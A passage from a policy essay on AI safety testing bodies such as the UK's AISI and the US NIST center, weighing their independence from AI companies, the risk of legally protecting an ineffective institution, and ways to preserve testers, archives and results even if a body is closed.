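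The public bodies are not fully independent of the companies either. According to techUK, the British government's new biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. But ministers can replace that support with public money if it starts to influence the tests, whereas a small firm that lost its largest client might have to close.

The objection is strongest for common tests that any competent firm can run. A government could leave more of these to private evaluators and concentrate its own staff on secret work, unreleased models and advice to ministers. It would still need enough testers of its own to notice when a contractor does a poor job.

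### The risk of protecting a bad institution

Protecting an AI safety body also makes it harder to close when it deserves to close. It may do poor work, serve the interests of the companies it tests, or keep going after the problem it was meant to solve has changed.

There are already some grounds for scrutiny. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked AISI for a meeting almost two months earlier and got no confirmation until that week. In the United States, NIST has run a consortium of companies and universities on AI testing since 2024, with about 280 members at its largest. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Without such records, outsiders can hardly tell whether the work is worth preserving.

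The American center's purpose has changed as well. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed helping American AI spread at home and abroad among the center's main concerns. The center's duties now include ensuring American dominance of international standards and resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. A law that protected the center as it is now could also protect these aims, and a later government that wanted an independent safety tester would have to change the law first.

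The risk is much smaller when a government protects the capacities but allows the organisation itself to be closed. A roster, an archive and a shared series of tests can be kept after the body that created them closes. If AISI became ineffective, Parliament could replace it and give its successor the old results, the trained testers and the working relationships with partners. UNMOVIC took over from UNSCOM in much this way.

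A statutory right to be consulted is harder to separate from the organisation, so it should come with more conditions. An act could let the right expire after five years unless Parliament renewed it, and require the body to publish its methods and mistakes as far as security allows. The renewal decision would give opponents a regular chance to close the body and supporters a reason to keep evidence of what it had achieved.

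Good backups could make closure more likely, because ministers could claim that nothing important would be lost. AISI's supporters may therefore be reluctant to fund them. But if AISI's testers, results and partnerships would survive, a mistaken closure would do less harm, and a later government would have much more to rebuild with.
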